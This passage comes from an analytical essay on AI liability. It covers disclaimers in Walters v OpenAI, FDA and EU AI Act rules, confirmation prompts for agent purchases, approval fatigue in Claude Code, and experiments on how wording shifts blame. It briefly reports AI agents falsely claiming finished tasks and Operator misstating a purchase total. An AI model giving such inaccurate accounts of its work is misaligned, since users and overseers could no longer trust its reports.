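Cason relied on OpenAI's warnings for the first two grounds. She reasoned that the general disclaimers and ChatGPT's messages about the link and its own cutoff date gave Riehl reason to doubt the output. She also treated OpenAI's openness about errors as a sign that it had taken care. OpenAI's warnings to Riehl therefore helped defeat a claim by Walters, who took no part in the conversation.

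*Walters v OpenAI* is a poor test of whether warnings protect people, though. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had the press release and the complaint, so he could spot an error that most readers would have missed. Goldman considers the claim so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance, and adds that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to rule out defamation, similar lawsuits will fail (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Tedone expects the court's assumption that readers are sceptical to become harder to defend as people come to trust AI with everyday and professional decisions (*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, 2026).

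In June 2026, a Munich court gave disclaimers much less weight in a case about false claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The court's reason was that the summaries are Google's "own words", according to the title of Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defences that users can check the claims themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. ASIS International reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and that Google will appeal. German courts can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without finding that the company was careless, so OpenAI's second ground in Georgia would not have helped Google much.

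US courts may also move away from *Walters*. In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a claim that Google's Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault against him (Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

### Staying outside medical device regulation

In the US, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and its maker may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions software must meet to qualify. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes how the agency reads the law.

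The table applies the conditions to a program that helps a hospital doctor choose an antibiotic, drawing on several of the FDA's examples.

| Condition | A version that can stay exempt | A change that makes it a device |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, test signals or patterns such as heart traces | Uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and past prescriptions | Also analyses spectroscopy data to identify the infection |
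| It displays or analyses medical information | Uses patient records and accepted guidelines | Uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Offers options for the doctor to consider | Directs the treatment, or advises the patient instead |
| The professional can independently review the basis of the advice | Shows the patient data, the guideline and any missing information | Hides its inputs, or raises an alarm about sepsis that leaves no time to review |

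A line telling doctors to use their own judgement doesn't satisfy the fourth condition. The FDA describes a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its labelling identifies the purpose, the users and the patients, and doctors have time to consider the options. The program is still a device because doctors can't see which inputs it used or which variables drove its advice, and they aren't told enough about the data behind it. To keep such a program exempt, the developer has to build a display that shows this information and write a plain account of how the software works and how well it performed in tests.

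Here a developer has to justify the tool framing through the software's design, as in the second prediction of the earlier model. An agent that ordered the antibiotic itself would replace the doctor's judgement and so lose the exemption. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, advises developers who want to avoid device regulation to design their software to fit the guidance and to invest in transparency.

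The exemption also gives developers a reason to leave out some useful features. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can escape enforcement, but the same program becomes a focus of FDA oversight if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when people are in a hurry. A developer can still sell the urgent prediction as a regulated device, but a small company might decide it isn't worth the expense.

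For decisions that aren't urgent, the exemption depends on whether doctors *can* review the advice, and some won't. The FDA has also loosened the third condition. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments. The agency now won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors may find a single answer easier to accept without thinking than a list.

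OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare closely follow the exemption. Customers must verify the output, exercise independent judgement and avoid relying "primarily or solely" on it, and they may not use the product to analyse medical images or heart traces. The similarity suggests that OpenAI's lawyers had the exemption in mind, though the terms give no reason for the wording. The clause alone wouldn't qualify the product for the exemption, because it makes doctors responsible for checking the output, while the FDA asks whether the software gives them what they need to check it.

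No version of the exemption covers software that advises patients. OpenAI relies on a simpler statement about its services in general, that they are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". US regulators don't have to accept that statement, since they can also infer a product's intended use from its advertising and how the company sells it. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns companies that marketing still drives their regulatory risk. A developer that says its product isn't intended for diagnosis therefore also has to avoid advertising it for that use.

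### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies even more on the developer's own words. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider, usually the developer, specifies in its instructions, "promotional or sales materials and statements" and technical documentation. This purpose largely determines whether the system counts as high-risk and therefore carries duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight.

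Software for ranking job applicants is on the Act's high-risk list, for example, but a general writing assistant isn't. Suppose the assistant's developer forbids customers to use it for recruitment, and an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway. The employer has changed the assistant's intended purpose, so the employer generally takes on the provider's duties. The original developer would normally have to give the employer information and technical access, but it doesn't have to if it clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

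The developer can achieve all this without changing the software, as long as its marketing doesn't contradict the exclusion. A customer story on its website about a recruiter who now draws up shortlists in half the time would undermine the exclusion. So the Act gives developers a reason to write exclusions and have lawyers check the sales material, but it doesn't require the assistant to refuse when someone uploads 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. The exclusion is therefore close to the free label in the earlier model.

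Another exception gives developers more reason to change the design. A system on the high-risk list is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk and does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a common format. The exception never covers systems that profile people, so software that scores applicants from their personal data stays high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every score. The FDA's exemption, by contrast, depends on that kind of human review.

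Once a system is classified as high-risk, its provider must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a list of forbidden uses is no longer enough. This gives providers a strong incentive to keep their systems out of that category.

### Advice, investments and entertainment

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI reworded its usage policies to forbid using its products for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably qualified person takes part. Some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on ChatGPT giving legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request, and OpenAI said it hadn't changed the model's behavior.

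This is unusually clear evidence of a company revising a disclaimer without changing the product. The revision may still have legal value. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim requires something like an agreement to give legal advice, which the policy makes harder to establish. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, suggested that OpenAI could countersue users for breaking its terms. He expected people without lawyers to keep using ChatGPT for legal advice and to suffer most from the policy.

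OpenAI takes a similar approach to finance. It sells ChatGPT for Financial Services but describes the output as "for informational purposes only" and denies giving financial or investment advice. It tells users to consult a qualified adviser "where appropriate" and says they remain responsible for their decisions. In the US, businesses paid to give investment advice generally have to register, so this wording may be meant for regulators as well as for customers who lose money.

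Microsoft's (2025) terms for the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant, took effect on 24 October 2025 and include the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Yet the same terms cover shopping through Copilot and "Actions", tasks that Copilot carries out for the user and for which the user is "solely responsible". The terms generally don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product.

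After the sentence spread on social media in 2026, Microsoft conceded that it no longer reflected how people use Copilot and needed updating, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* traces the sentence to when the chatbot was part of the Bing search engine. But the phrase remained in the terms after Microsoft had "rewritten and reorganized" them in October 2025, when it added the parts on shopping and actions.

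It is unclear whether Microsoft has since removed the entertainment wording. Microsoft (2026) listed changes to its broader services agreement that took effect on 30 September, including a new name for the Copilot section. The list doesn't mention the wording, but Copilot has its own terms. The wording probably offers little protection anyway, because a company that invites people to shop with its product would struggle to persuade a court that they should have treated it as entertainment.

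### Fewer warnings in the answers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found few disclaimers in chatbots' medical answers, which suggests that liability doesn't simply produce more and more of them. Between February and April 2025, they put 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, to models released from 2022 onwards. They also asked models that can read images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs. They submitted each question and image three times and counted the answers that explicitly warned that the model wasn't a medical professional or that its answer couldn't replace medical advice.

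| Model's release year | Answers to medical questions with a warning | Answers about medical images with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | – |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | – |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last figure for images looks wrong, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, included warnings with its answers on 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four models is about 10%. The text figures fit the results for individual models better, and two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no warnings.

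Models didn't always include warnings where they mattered most. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. When interpreting images, models included warnings more often if the image showed something serious. More accurate models included them less often, perhaps because developers thought they were less necessary, though even an accurate model can be wrong about a tumour.

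The study has two important gaps. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, so they may have missed models that replaced "I am not a doctor" with a more useful referral. They also tested the models through the API, which leaves out the notices in consumer apps, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box about possible mistakes.

Even so, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal risk makes companies put warnings everywhere. OpenAI kept medical disclaimers in its terms while its newer models dropped them from their answers. Lost revenue could explain the difference, because a warning in every answer irritates users and makes the product seem less capable, whereas hardly anyone sees a clause in the terms. If so, liability leads to disclaimers mainly where they don't reduce revenue. But Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why the warnings disappeared, and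 training models to sound fluent and helpful may have removed them without anyone deciding to. Their tests also ended before the Raine family sued OpenAI, so the results can't show how developers responded to the recent lawsuits.

### Do warnings work?

Restoring the lost warnings would help only if people noticed them. The browsing study by Bakos and colleagues found that hardly any shoppers open licence terms, so the disclaimers that companies have kept are the ones users are least likely to read. Some evidence also suggests that people check less when an AI summary is available. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) cites browsing data from Pew Research in which people clicked on an ordinary search result about 15% of the time without an AI Overview and 8% with one. Some people who didn't click may have found a correct answer in the overview, and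 the data don't show whether a warning would have changed anything.

Warnings that interrupt people work better, though results vary with the design. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings. In Chrome, they clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with 33% in Firefox.

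The closest evidence on chatbots comes from *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. They asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them consult a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. These results support attaching warnings to doubtful answers, but not a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen.

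Suppose 30 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. If every answer carries the same disclaimer, a user has to check all 1,000 to find the errors. If the chatbot instead flags 100 answers that include 20 of the errors, the user can find two thirds of the errors by checking only those 100.

Developers may still prefer the general notice for legal reasons. It covers all 30 errors, whereas selective flags leave 10 wrong answers without a warning, and a claimant could argue that the missing flag made the answer look safe. *Walters* doesn't clearly favour either kind of warning. Cason relied on both OpenAI's general disclaimers and ChatGPT's specific messages that it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period, though the specific messages were much more useful to Riehl.

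There is still a good argument for rewarding honest disclaimers. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the *Walters* decision because it encourages companies to disclose their products' faults and work to reduce them, and journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. If courts treated every warning as an admission of guilt, companies would learn not to disclose faults. Accurate warnings also help users foresee losses, and only users who can foresee losses will pay less for a riskier product, which gives its developer a reason to make it safer.

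The argument is much stronger for disclaimers that people can use than for ones that contradict the rest of the product. A user who reads "I can't open that link" knows what to check. "For entertainment purposes only" takes Microsoft no effort to write and doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust Copilot with a purchase. Courts could encourage useful warnings by asking whether the user could have acted on them.

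These warnings help only if somebody reads the output before it causes harm. Riehl had 90 minutes to doubt the accusation on his screen. In the heating example, the agent sent its command to the boiler while the landlord was asleep, and the tenant had no output to check. Advice to "verify important information" is useless once an agent has acted. A developer that wants to rely on warnings therefore has a reason to have a person review the system's output before it takes effect, or else to fall back on contract clauses that make users responsible for an agent's actions.

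## Confirmation prompts, permissions and supervision

A confirmation prompt can prevent harm by letting the user catch a mistake, and it gives the developer a record of consent to point to later if the user approves the action. Developers benefit from both, so they could be adding the prompt mainly for safety or mainly to protect themselves from blame.

### One purchase, step by step

OpenAI's Dots agents can now pay for things (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The feature launched on 13 November for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. The table shows what would happen if Fowler used it to buy his eggs.

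| Step | What happens | Harm it can prevent | Evidence of consent it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | Fowler adds a card, and the agent gets a payment token in place of the card details | Theft or reuse of the card number | He chose to let the agent pay |
| Limits set | He tells the agent what it may buy and for how much | Purchases that are too large or of the wrong kind | A record of what he authorised |
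| Action proposed | He sees the items and the total | A wrong item, quantity or price | What he could see before paying |
| Risk judged | Every purchase counts as needing approval | A purchase that the software wrongly treats as harmless | None |
| Confirmation asked | He picks a card and approves with Face ID or a fingerprint | A purchase he never wanted | Strong evidence that he approved this total |
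| Action taken | The shop receives the payment, and his card's dispute protections still apply | Some losses that he discovers later | A payment record at the card company |
| Log kept | The developer stores what the agent did | The same error happening again | A history that either side can use in a dispute |

OpenAI's announcement and Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) describe the token, the review and the security check. OpenAI tells users in its terms to set limits. The log comes from a general recommendation by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The last two columns are inferences.

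Wallet improves on Operator most by requiring a security check for every purchase, so an agent that overlooks the risk still shouldn't be able to pay. Operator had to recognise that it was about to spend money and then ask, and when it failed to ask, nothing else stopped the checkout. Wallet's check protects only payments that go through Wallet, however. Fowler had logged Operator in to grocery accounts that already held his card details, and an agent with that kind of access might not need Wallet.

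Stripe's Link has a similar control for agents. Users must approve each purchase biometrically and can't use a password, which is meant to ensure that a human is approving. Link also caps what an agent can spend. A $50 cap wouldn't have prevented Fowler's egg purchase, but it would block a $2,000 laptop even if he approved it without looking.

The log's accuracy depends on its source. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't, such as deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Operator likewise told Fowler that it had spent $19.68 when it had spent $31.43. A log would help users find such errors if it recorded payments and commands directly, but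 could hide them if it consisted of the agent's own summaries.

OpenAI doesn't plan to keep asking users to confirm everything. Steele reports that it expects users to delegate more purchasing over time. The main evidence of consent would then be the limits the user set in advance, and a vague limit such as "buy groceries when we run low" leaves a lot open to dispute.

### A law that rewards the confirmation step

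Section 10 of UETA, the electronic transactions law, lets people cancel a mistaken order if the seller's software gave them no chance to correct it. The official comment, which accompanies *Effect of change or error* in the Colorado Revised Statutes (2002), says the section gives businesses "incentives" to build in safeguards. It suggests that the software show a "confirmation screen" before accepting an order, or send the order back and wait for the customer to accept it again.

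Suppose a shopper mistakenly tells a shop's ordering bot to send 100 mugs instead of 1. If there is no review step, the shopper can cancel. If the bot first displays "100 mugs, $3,000" and the shopper clicks "confirm", the shopper loses this right and has to rely on other law, such as the general law of mistake. This applies even if the shopper never looked at the number, because the rule depends on whether the shopper had an opportunity to catch the error.

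Under the official comment, the right covers only mistakes made by people. A mistake by the electronic agent is a "system error", and the outcome depends on any security procedure the parties had agreed or on the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the rule more widely. They suggest that customers could reverse a purchase made by their own shopping agent if the agent's provider gave them no chance to correct it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. The comment contradicts this reading, but a developer's lawyers may prefer adding a review step to litigating the question.

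The law of mistake is a poor substitute for having the shopper check the order. Stern and Greenwood describe an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for someone attending a conference in Paris, Texas. To escape the contract, the traveller would have to show, among other things, that she didn't bear the risk of the mistake, and either that the hotel had reason to know of it or that enforcing the booking would be unconscionable. A note on the reservation mentioning a conference in Texas might give the hotel reason to know, but Fowler's grocery order contained no such clue.

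A review step also helps the developer in a way that doesn't depend on section 10. Stern and Greenwood write that a customer who could have corrected an error and didn't has arguably ratified the purchase, meaning adopted it as their own. They therefore recommend the same screen both to prevent errors and to reduce the provider's liability.

### What lawyers tell engineers

In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, written for the law firm Fenwick, Melcher, Culp and Harned tell developers that "design choices are legal choices". They recommend agents that pause to show users a website's terms and wait for them to accept, or at least record the terms and show them afterwards. They also recommend audit logs and ways to pass a problem to a human. They advise developers to document their design choices, because a later dispute over who pays may depend on the steps they can prove they took.

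The Future of Privacy Forum goes further and links legal risk to autonomy. It lists confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size as ways to stop customers from cancelling transactions, and gives the risk of cancellation as a reason why many platforms "are still not operating totally independently." This is the restraining effect described in the earlier model. But the Forum is an outside observer and quotes no developer who kept a prompt for this reason. A shopping agent that asks before paying may also sell better than one that doesn't, which would give developers another reason to keep the prompt.

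Slightly more direct evidence comes from a business that uses agents. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic customer story, describes an engineer, Kai, who had built his own system for sending sensitive actions to a human reviewer. Engineers hated approving every step, but skipping approval was too dangerous from a "company security and legal standpoint". The story is marketing and doesn't separate the security worry from the legal one, but it does describe legal concerns affecting how much engineers let an agent do alone.

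### How often agents ask

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), an OpenAI safety document, reports a test of whether the company's agents request confirmation when they should. ChatGPT agent asked before 91.0% of the relevant actions, and two versions of Operator did so before 90.8% and 92.1%. ChatGPT agent scored 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

An agent with a 9% chance of missing each required confirmation has a 61% chance of missing at least one in a task that requires ten. OpenAI considers 91% an underestimate because of flaws in the test, and the perfect score on payments suggests that the missed prompts were mostly for less serious actions. The card doesn't report how many payments OpenAI tested, so it's hard to tell how rare a failure like Fowler's had become.

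OpenAI also trained ChatGPT agent to refuse some requests. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the better version of Operator. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch Mode was one of the few controls designed to make users supervise an agent rather than just tell them to. OpenAI presented the feature as a launch measure that it might revisit.

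Other developers have published much less. Staufer and colleagues recorded what was publicly known about the controls on 30 agents at the end of 2025:

- Three agents that work through a command line asked before sensitive operations such as editing files.
- Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments.
- Five agents offered a mode for watching critical actions in real time.
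- Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that ran autonomously did not.
- Ten showed a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and six showed a summary.

The researchers read documents and looked at demos but did not test how the agents behaved, so a product with no documented stop button could still have one. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

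The index also gives reason to doubt that liability law alone determines these controls. ChatGPT agent and Perplexity's Comet were both sold in the US under much the same law. ChatGPT agent stopped for approval at checkout, while Staufer and colleagues found that Comet continued on its own after the user sent a request. HubSpot, which sells agents to businesses, required approval by default when a customer set up an agent, but agents that started automatically could run in the background without it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed no safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for nine of those 13.

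### Do users read what they approve?

Even a prompt that appears every time is useless if the user approves everything. Anthropic has published the most data on this, all of it about Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts at the time. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

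A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands planted early in a session, but only about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts.

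The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted to replace the prompts. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that people working on their own code could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

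Experienced users rely on prompts even less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so experienced users may have learned to trust the agent, or they may just have found the setting for automatic approval. People who dislike supervising may also be more likely to keep using an agent for 750 sessions.

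Users pay more attention to bigger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern the approach to the work rather than its safety. But programmers can understand a plan and have an opinion about it, whereas a request to approve another command after dozens of others interrupts their work.

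### The moral crumple zone

A user who has approved a harmful action is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, leaving confused pilots to fly the plane. Public discussion focused much more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

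Not every approval creates a moral crumple zone. A user who sees "one dozen eggs, $31.43" and confirms with a fingerprint has real control over the purchase. There is much less control when a user approves a long command at the end of a tiring session, though the log records both approvals as consent.

The earlier heating example shows how much a prompt's effect on blame can differ from its effect on safety. Without a prompt, the expected harm was $50 per building per year. A prompt costing $3 prevented $40 of that harm, assuming that landlords would catch four in five dangerous shutdowns. If they catch only 5%, like the testers late in their sessions, the prompt prevents $2.50 of harm, which is less than it costs.

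The developer might still want the prompt because it shifts liability to landlords. Suppose the developer would pay for all $50 of harm without a prompt, but with one, juries put 60% of the blame on landlords who clicked "approve", and those landlords can pay. The developer would then pay 40% of the remaining $47.50, or $19. The prompt saves it $31, of which $2.50 comes from preventing injuries and $28.50 from making landlords pay for them. A court could prevent this shift by treating careless approval as a foreseeable result of the design, as it might treat the use of a "don't ask me again" button. The developer would then have a reason to find out how many shutdowns landlords catch.

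### Alternatives to approving every step

Anthropic argues that good supervision requires being able to step in when it matters, but not approving every action. As evidence, it reports that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users but also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. On this view, experienced users behave like a manager who lets an employee work independently but monitors the work. Anthropic concludes that laws requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

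The argument against step-by-step approval is strong, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught, but the evidence that interruption works better is weaker. The Decoder points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. People who have stopped approving actions in advance also have more to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate doesn't mean they catch more problems. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Preventing something dangerous isn't among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have done that.

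Interrupting also requires someone who is watching and has time to react. Anthropic acknowledges that it suits software because programmers can test code and undo most changes before releasing it. It is a poor safeguard for a payment that takes a second, or a boiler that switches off while the landlord is asleep. Staufer and colleagues found that users of Comet and another browser agent couldn't easily intervene once a task had started.

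The agent can also decide when to stop. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. When the agent decides when to stop, the user gets fewer and better questions, but only if the agent recognises when it is unsure.

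Anthropic has since moved further from manual approval. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans used "auto mode" by default. In this mode, an automated check blocks risky actions and lets the rest through. The check caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These figures are less reliable than the experiment's, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

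This change fits poorly with the theory that developers add prompts to shift blame. If a command deleted a database under manual approval, Anthropic could point to the user who had approved it, whereas in auto mode its own software would have let the command through. Anthropic gave up some evidence of consent and took on more of the judgement, although its terms still make users responsible for what Claude does. The company says that auto mode is safer and less disruptive, and that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. In the terms of the earlier model, the revenue from more autonomy and the reduction in harm may have outweighed the lost legal protection.

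### Telling a safety control from a liability control

Developers rarely explain their motives, so it is more useful to look at what a control does. A control works mainly for safety if it appears where harm is likely and the user can judge the action, and if the developer measures whether it prevents harm. A control that doesn't meet these conditions may still help the developer in court. Measurement matters because a developer needs it to know whether a prompt prevents accidents, but not to obtain a record of consent.

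| Control | Is harm likely there? | Can the user judge? | What the developer has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent asks before a purchase | Yes | Usually, from the item and the price | How often the agent asked, in 2025, but not how often users caught an error |
| Claude Code asks before each command | Sometimes, though most commands are safe | Often not, especially late in a session | How many dangerous commands people caught, which was few |
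| Claude Code asks for approval of a plan | Sometimes | More easily than for a single command | How many plans users rejected, but not whether that prevented harm |
| A booking agent asks the user to accept a website's terms | Rarely | Hardly, since almost nobody reads them | No published figures |

The last row comes from advice by Melcher and colleagues and is the clearest liability control of the four. Pausing to show the terms may bind the user to them and make the website's operator more willing to admit the agent. The pause is unlikely to prevent an accident, and it adds another prompt for the user to click through, which could make the useful prompts less effective.

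Purchase confirmations easily pass the first two parts of the test, so their main weakness is the missing measurement. OpenAI could supply it by occasionally showing volunteers a wrong item or an inflated total and counting how many notice, much as Anthropic did with commands. Developers can also fail the test in their contracts. Cursor describes its approval controls as "aids only", which suggests its lawyers don't want customers to rely on them, although the controls may work well in practice.

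A control can pass the test and still not protect everyone. A confirmation prompt asks the user, who may not be the person at risk. A landlord who reads "Switch off the heating until morning? Saves $40" can fully understand the question and still say yes, because the landlord saves the money while the tenant is left in the cold. A minimum temperature that neither the agent nor the landlord can override protects third parties such as the tenant better than any confirmation prompt, even though it creates no evidence of consent.

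## How the two descriptions affect blame and sales

A record that the user clicked "approve" protects a developer only if people treat the user as the one who acted. How a company describes its product could influence that judgement, and psychologists have begun to test whether it does. The description also has to sell the product, and the wording that sells best may not attract the least blame.

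### An experiment about a portrait

In 2018 Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500, after telling the public that an artificial intelligence had created it. The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had chosen and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose code Obvious had apparently reused, got nothing. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments based on the sale.

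In the second experiment, about 320 people recruited online read a short story about a similar artwork. One version described the AI as a tool that a human artist used. The other used human-like language and described the AI as an artist that acted independently. The participants rated how responsible everyone was for the outcome, which was either a successful sale or a fine for breaking copyright law. They also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans.

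Agent wording led people to assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist. People also allocated more of the award or fine to the technologist and less to the artist. There was no clear change for the curator who picked the image or for the crowd whose pictures had trained the algorithm. The pattern was similar for good and bad outcomes.

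If the artist stands for the user and the technologist for the developer, this result suggests that tool wording benefits developers, because it leaves more of the blame with the user. The result also contradicts the common claim that agent language always shields the people who make AI. Readers who saw the AI as the creator, rather than the artist, may have traced responsibility back to whoever made the AI, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

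The comparison with AI products is loose, however. In the first experiment, the artist also trained the algorithm, which is the developer's job today. The AI in the agent version both did more and sounded more human, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which difference mattered.

### Evidence for a shield, and for no effect

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, reached the opposite conclusion about companies. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous cold remedy, which put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the remedy, while in the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. After accounting for the students' experience with AI in a regression,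 Petersen and Almor found that students assigned less responsibility to the company when they read the agent version.

This is weak evidence that agent language protects developers. The average rating for the company was higher with agent wording (72 out of 100, compared with 69), so the effect appears only in the regression. Both versions also ended with families preparing a large lawsuit against the company, which may have led readers to blame it.

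How researchers measure blame can also change the result. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. When asked to divide 100% of the responsibility, participants gave the company 23% if they had read about Tony and 29% if they hadn't. But in another of Joo's experiments, where participants rated each party separately, giving the AI a personality didn't reduce the company's blame and, if anything, raised it slightly.

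The cleanest test of a label is *Hazardous machinery* (2023), in which Dawtry and Callan described workplace accidents to 145 people and changed only whether an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" was involved. People blamed the robot more, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. They blamed the safety manager the same amount in both versions, which suggests that people can blame a machine more without blaming a human less.

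*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these wording experiments, which found little or no effect. The analysis covered 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems. One version of a chatbot article said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings for all three rankings. For chatbots alone, it favoured no difference for the developer but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

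To check that reading could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the articles didn't noticeably change how they ranked users and developers for blame. The check therefore doesn't show that the rankings were sensitive enough to detect an effect of wording. Rankings also miss small shifts, because someone who goes from assigning the developer 70% of the blame to assigning it 50% may still rank it first.

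### Autonomy matters more than the label

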